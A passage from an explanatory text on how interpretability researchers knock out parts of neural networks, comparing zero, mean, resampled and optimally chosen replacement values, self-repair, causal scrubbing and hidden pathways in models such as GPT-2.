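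The gap also appears in larger models and other tasks. On a set of science questions from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a circuit with 1 per cent of a Gemma 2 model's connections preserved 80.3 per cent of the model's right answers and 54.4 per cent of its wrong ones.

### When the right circuit depends on the knockout

Miller and colleagues also examined tiny transformers whose mechanisms were known because researchers had compiled them from short programs. One of them outputs, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries a signal from the input to an attention head, and the model uses only the part of that signal that encodes position.

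The connection carries information about position, which is the same at position 3 of every input. Resampling therefore leaves the information unchanged and makes the connection seem unnecessary, whereas setting the connection to zero destroys the information and makes the connection seem essential. The same happens with C, because C is always 1.

An earlier study had tested three automatic search methods on this model. The study used zero ablation to produce its list of correct connections, but the methods used or approximated resampling, and all three seemed to make errors. When Miller and colleagues replaced the list with one based on resampling, and adapted two of the methods to work on connections, all three recovered the circuit perfectly. They conclude that researchers must specify both the prompts and the knockout to define a correct circuit.

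### Swapped names and noise

Experimenters can also corrupt a prompt with noise, which they often add to the vectors that represent the input words. The disturbance then spreads through all the layers. Zhang and Nanda compared this method with swapping names. They either added strong noise to the second "John" or replaced that word with "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. They then restored the clean output of one head at a time, and counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average.

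When the effect was measured by the probability of the right name, swapping and noise detected different sets of heads, so experimenters using different methods could have drawn different diagrams of the same circuit. Swapping detected one of the three name movers, three of the four S-inhibition heads and neither of the two duplicate token heads. Noise detected none of the name movers, two S-inhibition heads and one duplicate token head.

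Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the model off-distribution. In clean sentences, the name movers give "Mary" 58 per cent of their attention. After a swap, they attend to the new right answer in the same way. After noise, they give 26 per cent to "Mary" and 21 per cent to "John". Restoring the S-inhibition heads repairs all of the logit difference after a swap but only about half of it after noise, so noise evidently disrupts more than the information about which name was repeated.

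The results also depend on how behaviour is measured. After a swap, the model gives the originally correct name a probability of only 0.03, so restoring a harmful head can lower it by at most 0.03. For this reason, Zhang and Nanda missed one of the two negative name movers when they used probability, but they found both with the logit difference, which can become negative. Researchers could miss a harmful part of an evolved agent in the same way if the agent's fitness is already near its minimum.

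They recommend swapping words rather than adding noise where a suitable substitute exists. But the result also depends on which words are swapped. Changing the second "John" missed most of the three name movers, while changing the first "John" and "Mary" revealed all of them with almost every method.

### Heads that make up for a loss

When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. Other heads now copied the name. Four of the eight backup heads closely resemble name movers, and the other four vary in behaviour. One of the negative name movers began to raise the logit difference.

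The backup heads change their output when the name movers are missing, whereas M2 holds the same value whether or not M1 is intact. Researchers call this change self-repair, although it happens within a single forward pass and the weights stay fixed.

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout during training had produced the backup heads. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for it. The model completed factual statements, such as which sport a person plays. The researchers replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with that layer's output on 15 other prompts.

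The researchers compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the logit of the model's answer. The total effect is how much that logit changes after the layer is knocked out and all later layers can respond. The total effect was often smaller than the direct effect, because when a layer in the middle of the network was knocked out, later layers restored about 70 per cent of the loss. This may be surprising, since later layers could also have failed, making the total effect larger.

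Part of this came from later attention layers that contributed more than before, and another part came from MLPs that normally lower the logit of the most likely answer. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later MLP subtracts 0.7 in response. If the head is knocked out, the MLP no longer subtracts anything, and the logit falls by only 0.3. No part has taken over the head's job, even though the result looks like repair. The harmful connection and its brake in the Space Invaders network cancelled each other in a similar way.

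### How much of the repair comes from the knockout

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for individual heads on ordinary text across several model families. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head with a direct effect of 0.5 is knocked out and the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair for many heads in later layers, but the amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the logit rose after the knockout.

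Even some heads in the last layer seemed to be repaired, in models where no other head or MLP could respond to them. The cause was the final rescaling of the running sum. The model divides the sum by a number S that is proportional to its length. If a knockout shortens the sum, the new number S′ is smaller, and everything that remains in the sum counts for more:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

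Suppose the original logit is 10, the head's direct effect of 0.5 is removed, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5, so a shrinkage of 2 per cent has offset more than a third of the loss. If S/S′ were 1.06, the logit would rise by 0.07, and the head would appear harmful.

How much the sum shrinks depends on the replacement value. Rushing and Nanda examined the tokens for which one head in a small model mattered most. The sum became shorter for 100 per cent of these tokens when the head's output was replaced with zero, 98.75 per cent with the mean and 90.66 per cent with resampled values. Zero can shorten the sum most when the head's output points in the same direction as the rest of the sum. If the output has length 3 and the rest has length 4, the total length is 7. Replacing the output with zero reduces the total to 4, while replacing it with an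 unrelated vector of length 3, at a right angle to the rest, reduces it to 5.

On average, rescaling alone made up for roughly 30 per cent of a head's direct effect in many layers. Rushing and Nanda consider this figure rough because the ratio is unstable for individual tokens. They obtained it with resampled values, so rescaling can compensate for a knockout even when the head's output is not set to zero. An experimenter can prevent this by keeping S at its original value during the knockout.

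The remaining repair has several possible sources, and some of it may depend on the replacement value. Rushing and Nanda suggest that a signal in the running sum may indicate that a name still has to be copied, and that the name movers cancel this signal once they have copied it. Backup heads would then become active whenever the signal remains. The backup heads begin to copy names when they receive the running sum that the name movers normally read, which supports this idea. If the idea is right, setting a name mover's output to zero would leave the signal in place. A resampled output from a sentence in which the head copied another name might cancel the signal, and the backups would stay inactive.

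Partial repair is often tolerable when choosing which heads belong in a circuit, because the most important heads still stand out, though heads near the threshold may be wrongly included or excluded. It is a bigger problem when estimating how much each head contributes.

### Choosing between circuits of the same size

Researchers still use different replacement values. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero in its main experiments, but acknowledges that this choice is arbitrary and repeats the experiments with means. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) uses means, partly because causal scrubbing, a stricter test based on resampling, was much harder to pass. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) found that scores varied more with zero than with means, and warns that a set of heads can score well because zeroing removes interference from other heads.

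Sometimes the choice of replacement value makes no difference to the result. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), a model learns from examples in its prompt to add 1 to every sum. Knocking out the attention heads responsible for this extra step reduced accuracy on the altered task to 0 per cent and raised accuracy on ordinary addition to 100 per cent, whether the replacement was zero, a mean or a value matched to the individual prompt.

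Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, asked whether the score at least identifies the better of two circuits with the same number of parts. They made variants of known circuits by swapping some parts for others. They scored each variant by how closely its output probabilities matched the full model's, and used new prompts to test which variant gave the model's answers more often. For the second task in the table, they counted correct answers instead. The table gives the share of pairs in which the worse variant had the higher score.

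| Task | Resampled | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the indirect object (GPT-2 small) | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Completing a year so that it is later than another | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |

Replacing values with zero works worse than replacing them with the mean in one task and better in the other. The low rates for resampling are partly a result of the design, because Geng and colleagues also used resampled values to decide which variant was better. A test based on means might have favoured means. Among circuits that four automatic search methods found in language models, resampling still favoured the worse one in 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs, depending on the method.

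Geng and colleagues attribute many of these errors to the altered signals that a circuit receives when everything around it is knocked out. They selected 100 pairs that the score consistently ranked wrongly, and restored the intact model's signals on some of the connections outside the circuits. For 96 pairs, they found a set of connections whose restoration corrected the ranking, both on the prompts used for the search and on new ones. For 60 pairs, restoring about 5 per cent of the connection groups was enough.

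The search tried up to 50 sets for each pair and looked only for corrections. The result therefore shows that a few surrounding signals can determine which circuit scores higher, but not that restoring them would generally lead to the better choice. The search found corrections for 49 of the 50 errors that had occurred with resampled values. Each resampled value was a state that the model produces for a different sentence.

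## Choosing the replacement value that does least harm

Replacing part of a network with zero, a mean or a resampled value can lead to three different conclusions about that part. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) propose fixing the part at whichever constant changes the model's output least. They consider the remaining loss the best available estimate of how much the model depends on the part.

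### The best constant

Let M(x) be the intact model's output for an input x, and M(x, a) its output for the same input when the experimenter fixes the part at a. The optimal constant a* is the value of a that minimises

E[L(M(X, a), M(X))]

where L measures how far apart two outputs are, and E is the average over the inputs X of a particular task. Since the formula compares the altered model with the intact one, the altered model gains nothing by correcting the intact model's mistakes.

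No replacement that ignores the current input can do better than the best constant. The expected loss from a random value is an average of the losses from the constants it might take, so it cannot be lower than the smallest of them. In the three-node network, which computes C AND (M1 OR M2), accuracy is 1 with M1 fixed at 0 and 1/4 with M1 fixed at 1. Setting M1 by a coin flip gives the average of the two, 5/8.

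The case for the rule depends on distinguishing two kinds of damage. Replacing a state removes the information it gave the rest of the network about the current input. The new value may also mislead the network, which Li and Janson call "spoofing". It can make the network respond as if the input were a different one, or it can conflict with information from other parts of the network and produce a combination that never occurred in training.

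Suppose a model relies on one part to distinguish between two equally likely inputs. If the model lost this information, it could give each answer a probability of 1/2, for a loss of 1 bit (measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence). If an experimenter instead inserted the part's value from the other input, the model would give the wrong answer a probability of 1, and the loss would be infinite.

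Neither a constant nor a value from an unrelated input contains information about the current input. If the unrelated value does more harm than the best constant, the extra harm must come from misleading the network.

In a language model a state is a long vector, so nobody can try every constant. Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it with gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks. The mean would be the best constant if everything after the part were linear and L were the squared error. In other cases it may not be. For example, in the single-unit version of the three-node network with a threshold of 2.2, fixing M1 at its mean does harm, while fixing it at 0 does none.

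### Results in GPT-2

Li and Janson knocked out each of the 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs of GPT-2 small, one at a time, on the name-completion task of Wang and colleagues. For the median part, the loss with the best constant was 11.1 per cent of the loss with zero, 17.7 per cent of that with resampled values and 33.0 per cent of that with the mean. They argue that at least two-thirds of the damage measured with the other methods for a typical part comes from misleading replacement values.

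They also compared each method with counterfactual ablation, which takes the value from the same sentence with different names. Researchers favour this method because it disturbs little besides the names, but they have to construct suitable sentence pairs for every task. The best constant ranked the parts most like counterfactual ablation did, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.590 for zero and about 0.83 for means and resampled values.

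For whole circuits, Li and Janson trained constants for all the excluded parts together. With 1,000 connections kept, the best circuit under their rule had a loss 32 per cent lower than the best one under counterfactual ablation, 62 per cent lower than under mean ablation and 88 per cent lower than under resampling. The circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by hand also compared better under this rule. The best circuit of the same size improved on it by 29 per cent, whereas under the other methods even smaller circuits improved on it by about 85 per cent. Li and Janson count this in favour of their rule, since careful manual study had presumably found the important heads.

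That presumption is open to doubt, because Wang and colleagues' own tests had shown that their circuit was incomplete. A low loss can also overstate how well a circuit explains the model, since the same heads reproduced few of the model's mistakes when Zhang and colleagues tested them with trained constants.

A third experiment tested factual recall in GPT-2 XL, a larger model, with prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". Earlier researchers had added noise to the vectors that represent the subject, then restored parts of the model to see which ones recovered the answer. Li and Janson replaced those vectors with a trained constant. The average probability of the right answer fell from 30.6 per cent to 8.7 per cent, compared with 12.3 per cent under noise. The constant was chosen to do the least harm, but it lowered the probability further than noise did because noise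 leaves some of the original information in the vectors.

With the constant, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6 per cent of the lost probability, while no group of five attention layers recovered more than 20.2 per cent after noise. Groups centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered an average of only 1.7 per cent, compared with 7.0 per cent after noise. The constant gives a sharper picture of where the model retrieves the fact, but it is harder to say whether that picture is more accurate, because nobody knows independently which layers retrieve it.

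### What the best constant hides

In the three-node network, the best constant is 1 for C and 0 for M1, and neither replacement reduces accuracy. Replacing both M1 and M2 with constants makes the output constant too. The best choice is then 0 for both, which makes the network always output 0 and lowers accuracy by 1/4.

These are the neutral values of the AND and OR gates, but the experimenter finds them without knowing what the gates compute. The rule also gives a replacement value when no neutral value exists, such as for an input that selects which of two other inputs a gate passes on.

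M1 and M2 each score zero because each is a backup for the other. Li and Janson note that experimenters can combine their method with Shapley values, which works well in this network. With the best constants for every combination of knockouts, accuracy is 1 if either copy of T is intact and 3/4 otherwise, so C has a Shapley value of 0, and M1 and M2 have 1/8 each.

Results from GPT-2 small also suggest that the combination of knockouts can matter more than the replacement value. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tests methods for finding the backup heads in the name-completion task, scoring each on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Knocking out one head at a time scored between 0.603 and 0.753, depending on whether the replacement was zero, a mean, a resampled value or random noise with the same mean and spread. A ranking based on knocking heads out together scored between 0.941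 and 0.974 with the same four replacements.

The best constant also depends on the task. Suppose the three-node network has a second output, M1 AND M2, which should also equal T. Fixing M1 at 0 keeps the first output correct, while fixing it at 1 keeps the second correct. If a trial counts as correct only when both outputs are right, M1 = 0 lowers accuracy to 3/4 and M1 = 1 lowers it to 1/4. M1 then has an importance of zero for each output alone and 1/4 for the two together. The mix of inputs matters too. If T were 1 in three-quarters of trials, an experimenter who had to fix both M1 and M2 would do best to make the network always output 1.

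Li and Janson acknowledge a further risk, that the search for a good constant can activate a mechanism the intact network does not use. For example, a network might have a selector that is always 0, so that the output copies M1. If the selector were 1, the output would copy M3, another copy of T. Knocking out M1 alone raises the loss by at least 1/4. Knocking out M1 and the selector together does not raise it at all, because the best constant for the selector is 1, which makes the output copy M3. The larger knockout therefore makes M1 look dispensable, although the intact network uses it. Li and Janson consider this unlikely for complex tasks, since a model that kept many spare mechanisms would waste capacity.

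Even the best constant can overstate how much accuracy is lost to missing information. In the network whose output is K XOR X, where K is a fair coin and X is T XOR K, every constant for K gives an accuracy of 1/2. X alone carries no information about T, but a network that always answered 0 would be right in 3/4 of trials. Missing information therefore accounts for only half of the loss of 1/2. The other half arises because the output still follows X, which is useless without K.

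Computing time also limits the method. The best constants for a circuit depend on which parts it contains, so a search that tests thousands of candidate circuits would have to train new constants for each one. According to *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of finding circuits, optimal ablation takes too long to run as models grow.

### Two rules that draw values at random

Janzing and colleagues feed the open end of a cut connection with random values drawn at their usual frequencies. This rule requires no search and no task. When several connections are cut, they draw the values for each one separately, a choice supported by a second example. In a chain where X drives Y and Y drives Z, cutting both connections should leave three unrelated variables. If the two open ends received matching values, Y and Z would still be correlated.

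This rule also gives some redundant parts a score of zero. Janzing and colleagues describe a decoder that takes a majority vote over copies of one random bit. With five copies, cutting any two connections has no effect, while cutting all five removes a full bit of influence. They present their measure as one option among several and say that the right way to quantify influence may depend strongly on what the measure is for.

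Causal scrubbing, a method that Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced in 2022, makes the replacement value depend on a hypothesis. The experimenter draws a diagram of what the network supposedly computes and matches its nodes to parts of the network. The diagram then permits two kinds of replacement:

- If the hypothesis treats a value as irrelevant, the experimenter replaces it with the value from a randomly chosen input.
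- If the hypothesis assigns a meaning to a value, the experimenter replaces it with the value from another input for which that meaning is the same.

For example, suppose the hypothesis is that a part checks whether the first number in a list is greater than 3. Its value for the list 5, 6, 7 should then be interchangeable with its value for 8, 0, 4. The algorithm works back from the output to the input, making as many permitted replacements as it can in a single run. If the hypothesis is right, performance should not change.

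Redwood Research prefers resampling because it tests what researchers usually mean when they call a part unimportant, which is that the part's value contains no relevant information about the current input. They rarely mean that the network never reads the value, which would imply that even an enormous number could replace it without changing the output. A resampled value keeps everything typical of the part and breaks only the link to the current input. Setting the part to zero or to its mean also removes its normal variation, which in effect tests a slightly different network.

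The three rules give different results for the three-node network, and the table shows the loss of accuracy under each. For causal scrubbing, the hypothesis is that the listed nodes do not matter.

| Rule | C | M1 | M1 and M2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Separate random draws | 0 | 3/16 | 15/32 |
| Causal scrubbing | 0 | 3/16 | 3/8 |

The last two rows differ because causal scrubbing takes all of a gate's irrelevant inputs from a single other trial. Otherwise, the score would depend on whether the experimenter drew, for example, a layer of attention heads as one node or as twelve.

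All of the 3/16 for M1 comes from trials in which T is 0 and a false 1 from M1 reaches the output. By Li and Janson's standard, this is spoofing and should not count. By Redwood Research's standard, it correctly refutes the claim that M1 does not matter, because the network responds to M1's signal about T. Resampling tests whether the network uses M1's information, and replacing M1 with the best constant measures whether the network needs it.

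Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer that decides whether a sequence of parentheses is balanced. A hypothesis about which heads matter and what some of them read preserved 88 or 84 per cent of the model's performance, depending on which heads it described in detail. Describing all of them in detail reduced this to 72 per cent. On a second model, a simple account of how attention heads continue repeated text preserved only 35 per cent. Adding further pathways to the account raised this to 86 per cent.

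A high score does not prove a hypothesis. Causal scrubbing cannot distinguish two features that always occur together in the data. It can also give a high score to an incomplete hypothesis, such as one that omits parts whose only effect on the tested inputs is to suppress the right answer. Low scores are hard to interpret too. One co-author later wrote that they had thought they knew what the percentages meant but no longer did. In the same discussion, co-author Buck Shlegeris wrote that the main contribution had been negative results, which led the group to give up interpretability research a few months later.

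### States the intact network never produces

All three rules can put a network into an off-distribution state, such as M1 = 1 with M2 = 0 in the three-node network. The result of holding M1 at 1 depends on the OR gate's output for that combination, even though that output played no part in any normal trial.

Drawing M1 only from the values that fit the other nodes would avoid such states, but the knockout would then change nothing, because M2 determines M1 completely and the only value that fits is the one M1 already has. Li and Janson make the same point about language models, where the other neurons of a layer usually determine a neuron's value almost exactly, so nearly any replacement creates an unfamiliar combination. They consider this harmless if later parts respond to the new value as they would to the old one. But even an ordinary state can mislead if it belongs to a different input.

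*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses simple geometry to show that combining coordinates from normal states can easily produce an abnormal one. Suppose a network's normal states for one category fill a disc of radius r centred at the origin, including the points (r, 0) and (0, r). Combining the first coordinate of the first point with the second coordinate of the second gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and therefore outside the disc. Mixing coordinates is safe only if the normal states fill a box aligned with the axes. Grant and colleagues also found that three common methods of intervening on language models produce states that differ measurably from normal ones.

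Their main concern is a "hidden pathway", a part of the network that is inactive for all normal inputs but becomes active under an intervention. In their example, three units read a state of four numbers, and the network classifies the state as A if any unit is active. One normal A state activates the first unit, the other activates the second, and the two B states activate none. The experimenter adds the average difference between A and B to each B state. The network now classifies both as A, as intended, but one activates only the third unit, which no normal A state activates. A researcher who looked only at the output would wrongly conclude that the intervention had reproduced the usual mechanism.

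Grant and colleagues add that the effect disappears if the altered state is moved to the nearest point between the two normal A states. This is weaker support than it seems, because that point is the average of the two A states and activates no unit, so the network does not classify it as A either.

Researchers disagree about how often hidden pathways matter in practice. Liu and Chen (2026) recount in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* that Makelov and colleagues had shown that an intervention can succeed through a normally dormant pathway, and that Wu and colleagues had questioned how common such cases are. Nobody knows which successes are genuine in an ordinary model, so Liu and Chen planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt. After each successful intervention, Liu and Chen switched the pathways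 off to see whether the success depended on them.

Across 1.4 million interventions, two common measures of distance from normal states were poor predictors of false successes. On a task where the model chooses "he" or "she", they scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, so the false successes tended to lie closer to normal states than the genuine ones. This counts against trying to solve the problem by keeping altered states close to normal ones, as Grant and colleagues had tried to do. They had warned that reducing the distance would not rule out hidden pathways.

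A check later in the network worked better. Liu and Chen restricted every later unit to the range it covers in normal runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the model's preference disappeared. This check identified false successes with scores of 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed single units outside their usual range. The scores in the three larger models fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 when every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal, as with M1 = 1 and M2 = 0.

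Optimised interventions were especially prone to false success. One method uses training to find the direction in a state that carries a given piece of information. On the "he" or "she" task, when the planted pathways pushed units outside their usual range, 81 to 100 per cent of this method's successes relied mainly on those pathways. Optimal ablation also searches for values that produce a desired output, so it may carry a similar risk, though probably a smaller one, because a constant cannot bring in information about the current input, and any pathway it opens can only draw the answer from the parts that remain.

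Planted pathways show what can go wrong, but not how often. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions depended on units outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 per cent did on one grammar task, when the search excluded the direction that normally carries the answer. The check misses abnormal combinations of individually normal values, so the true rates could be higher.

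One response is that an intervention is always informative if the researcher describes it correctly. Holding M1 at 1 shows how the OR gate responds to M1 = 1 and M2 = 0, but it would be a mistake to present this as something the gate does in normal use. Grant and colleagues partly agree, since they hold that whether an abnormal state does harm depends on the claim it is meant to support. Someone who wants to know how a network would behave with a faulty part needs abnormal states.

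Several recent papers therefore treat the replacement value as part of the result. Zhang and colleagues evaluate a circuit only together with a stated rule for replacing everything outside it. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) measures how far an effect changes with the replacement values, instead of assuming that one circuit fits them all. Changing the values can make an extreme difference. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) tests its circuits with values from an altered prompt. With means instead, the circuits for one programming task scored 0.00 in two language models and 0.92 in a third.

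Researchers can describe an intervention precisely and still not know whether it is the right one to use. If they want to learn how the intact network works, they also need evidence that the altered network works the same way.

### Retraining after removal

Another way to deal with unfamiliar states is to train a network on them. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced ROAR ("remove and retrain"), a procedure for testing methods that rank a model's inputs by importance. The experimenter replaces the highest-ranked inputs, such as pixels in an image, with an uninformative value throughout the training and test data, then trains a new model on the altered data. If the new model is less accurate, unfamiliarity with the replacement value cannot be the cause, because the model saw that value during training.

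But the new model is not the one the experimenter set out to explain, and it may solve the task differently. In an experiment on small colour photographs, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that for three ranking methods, accuracy did not fall until 70 per cent of the pixels were gone. Those methods may have ranked the wrong pixels highest, or the remaining pixels may have held the same information. Either way, the result does not show which pixels the original model relied on. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) also notes that ROAR measures which inputs matter for a model's accuracy, not for a particular prediction.

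The same applies to internal parts. If an experimenter deletes K from the XOR network and retrains only the output gate, the gate can learn to always output 0. Accuracy is then 3/4, compared with 1/2 when K is replaced by the best constant, and the remaining loss is the unavoidable loss Ay describes. In the three-node network, retraining the output gates without M1 and M2 also gives 3/4. But if training can also change earlier parts, the network may build a new copy of T and return to an accuracy of 1. This would show that the task can be done without M1 and M2, but not what they did before.

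Training can also prepare a network for a later knockout. Li and Janson agree that zero is an accurate replacement value for a network trained with dropout, because such a network can learn to treat 0 as "missing". But they object that dropout also encourages a network to spread each computation over many parts, which makes it harder to tell what each part does.
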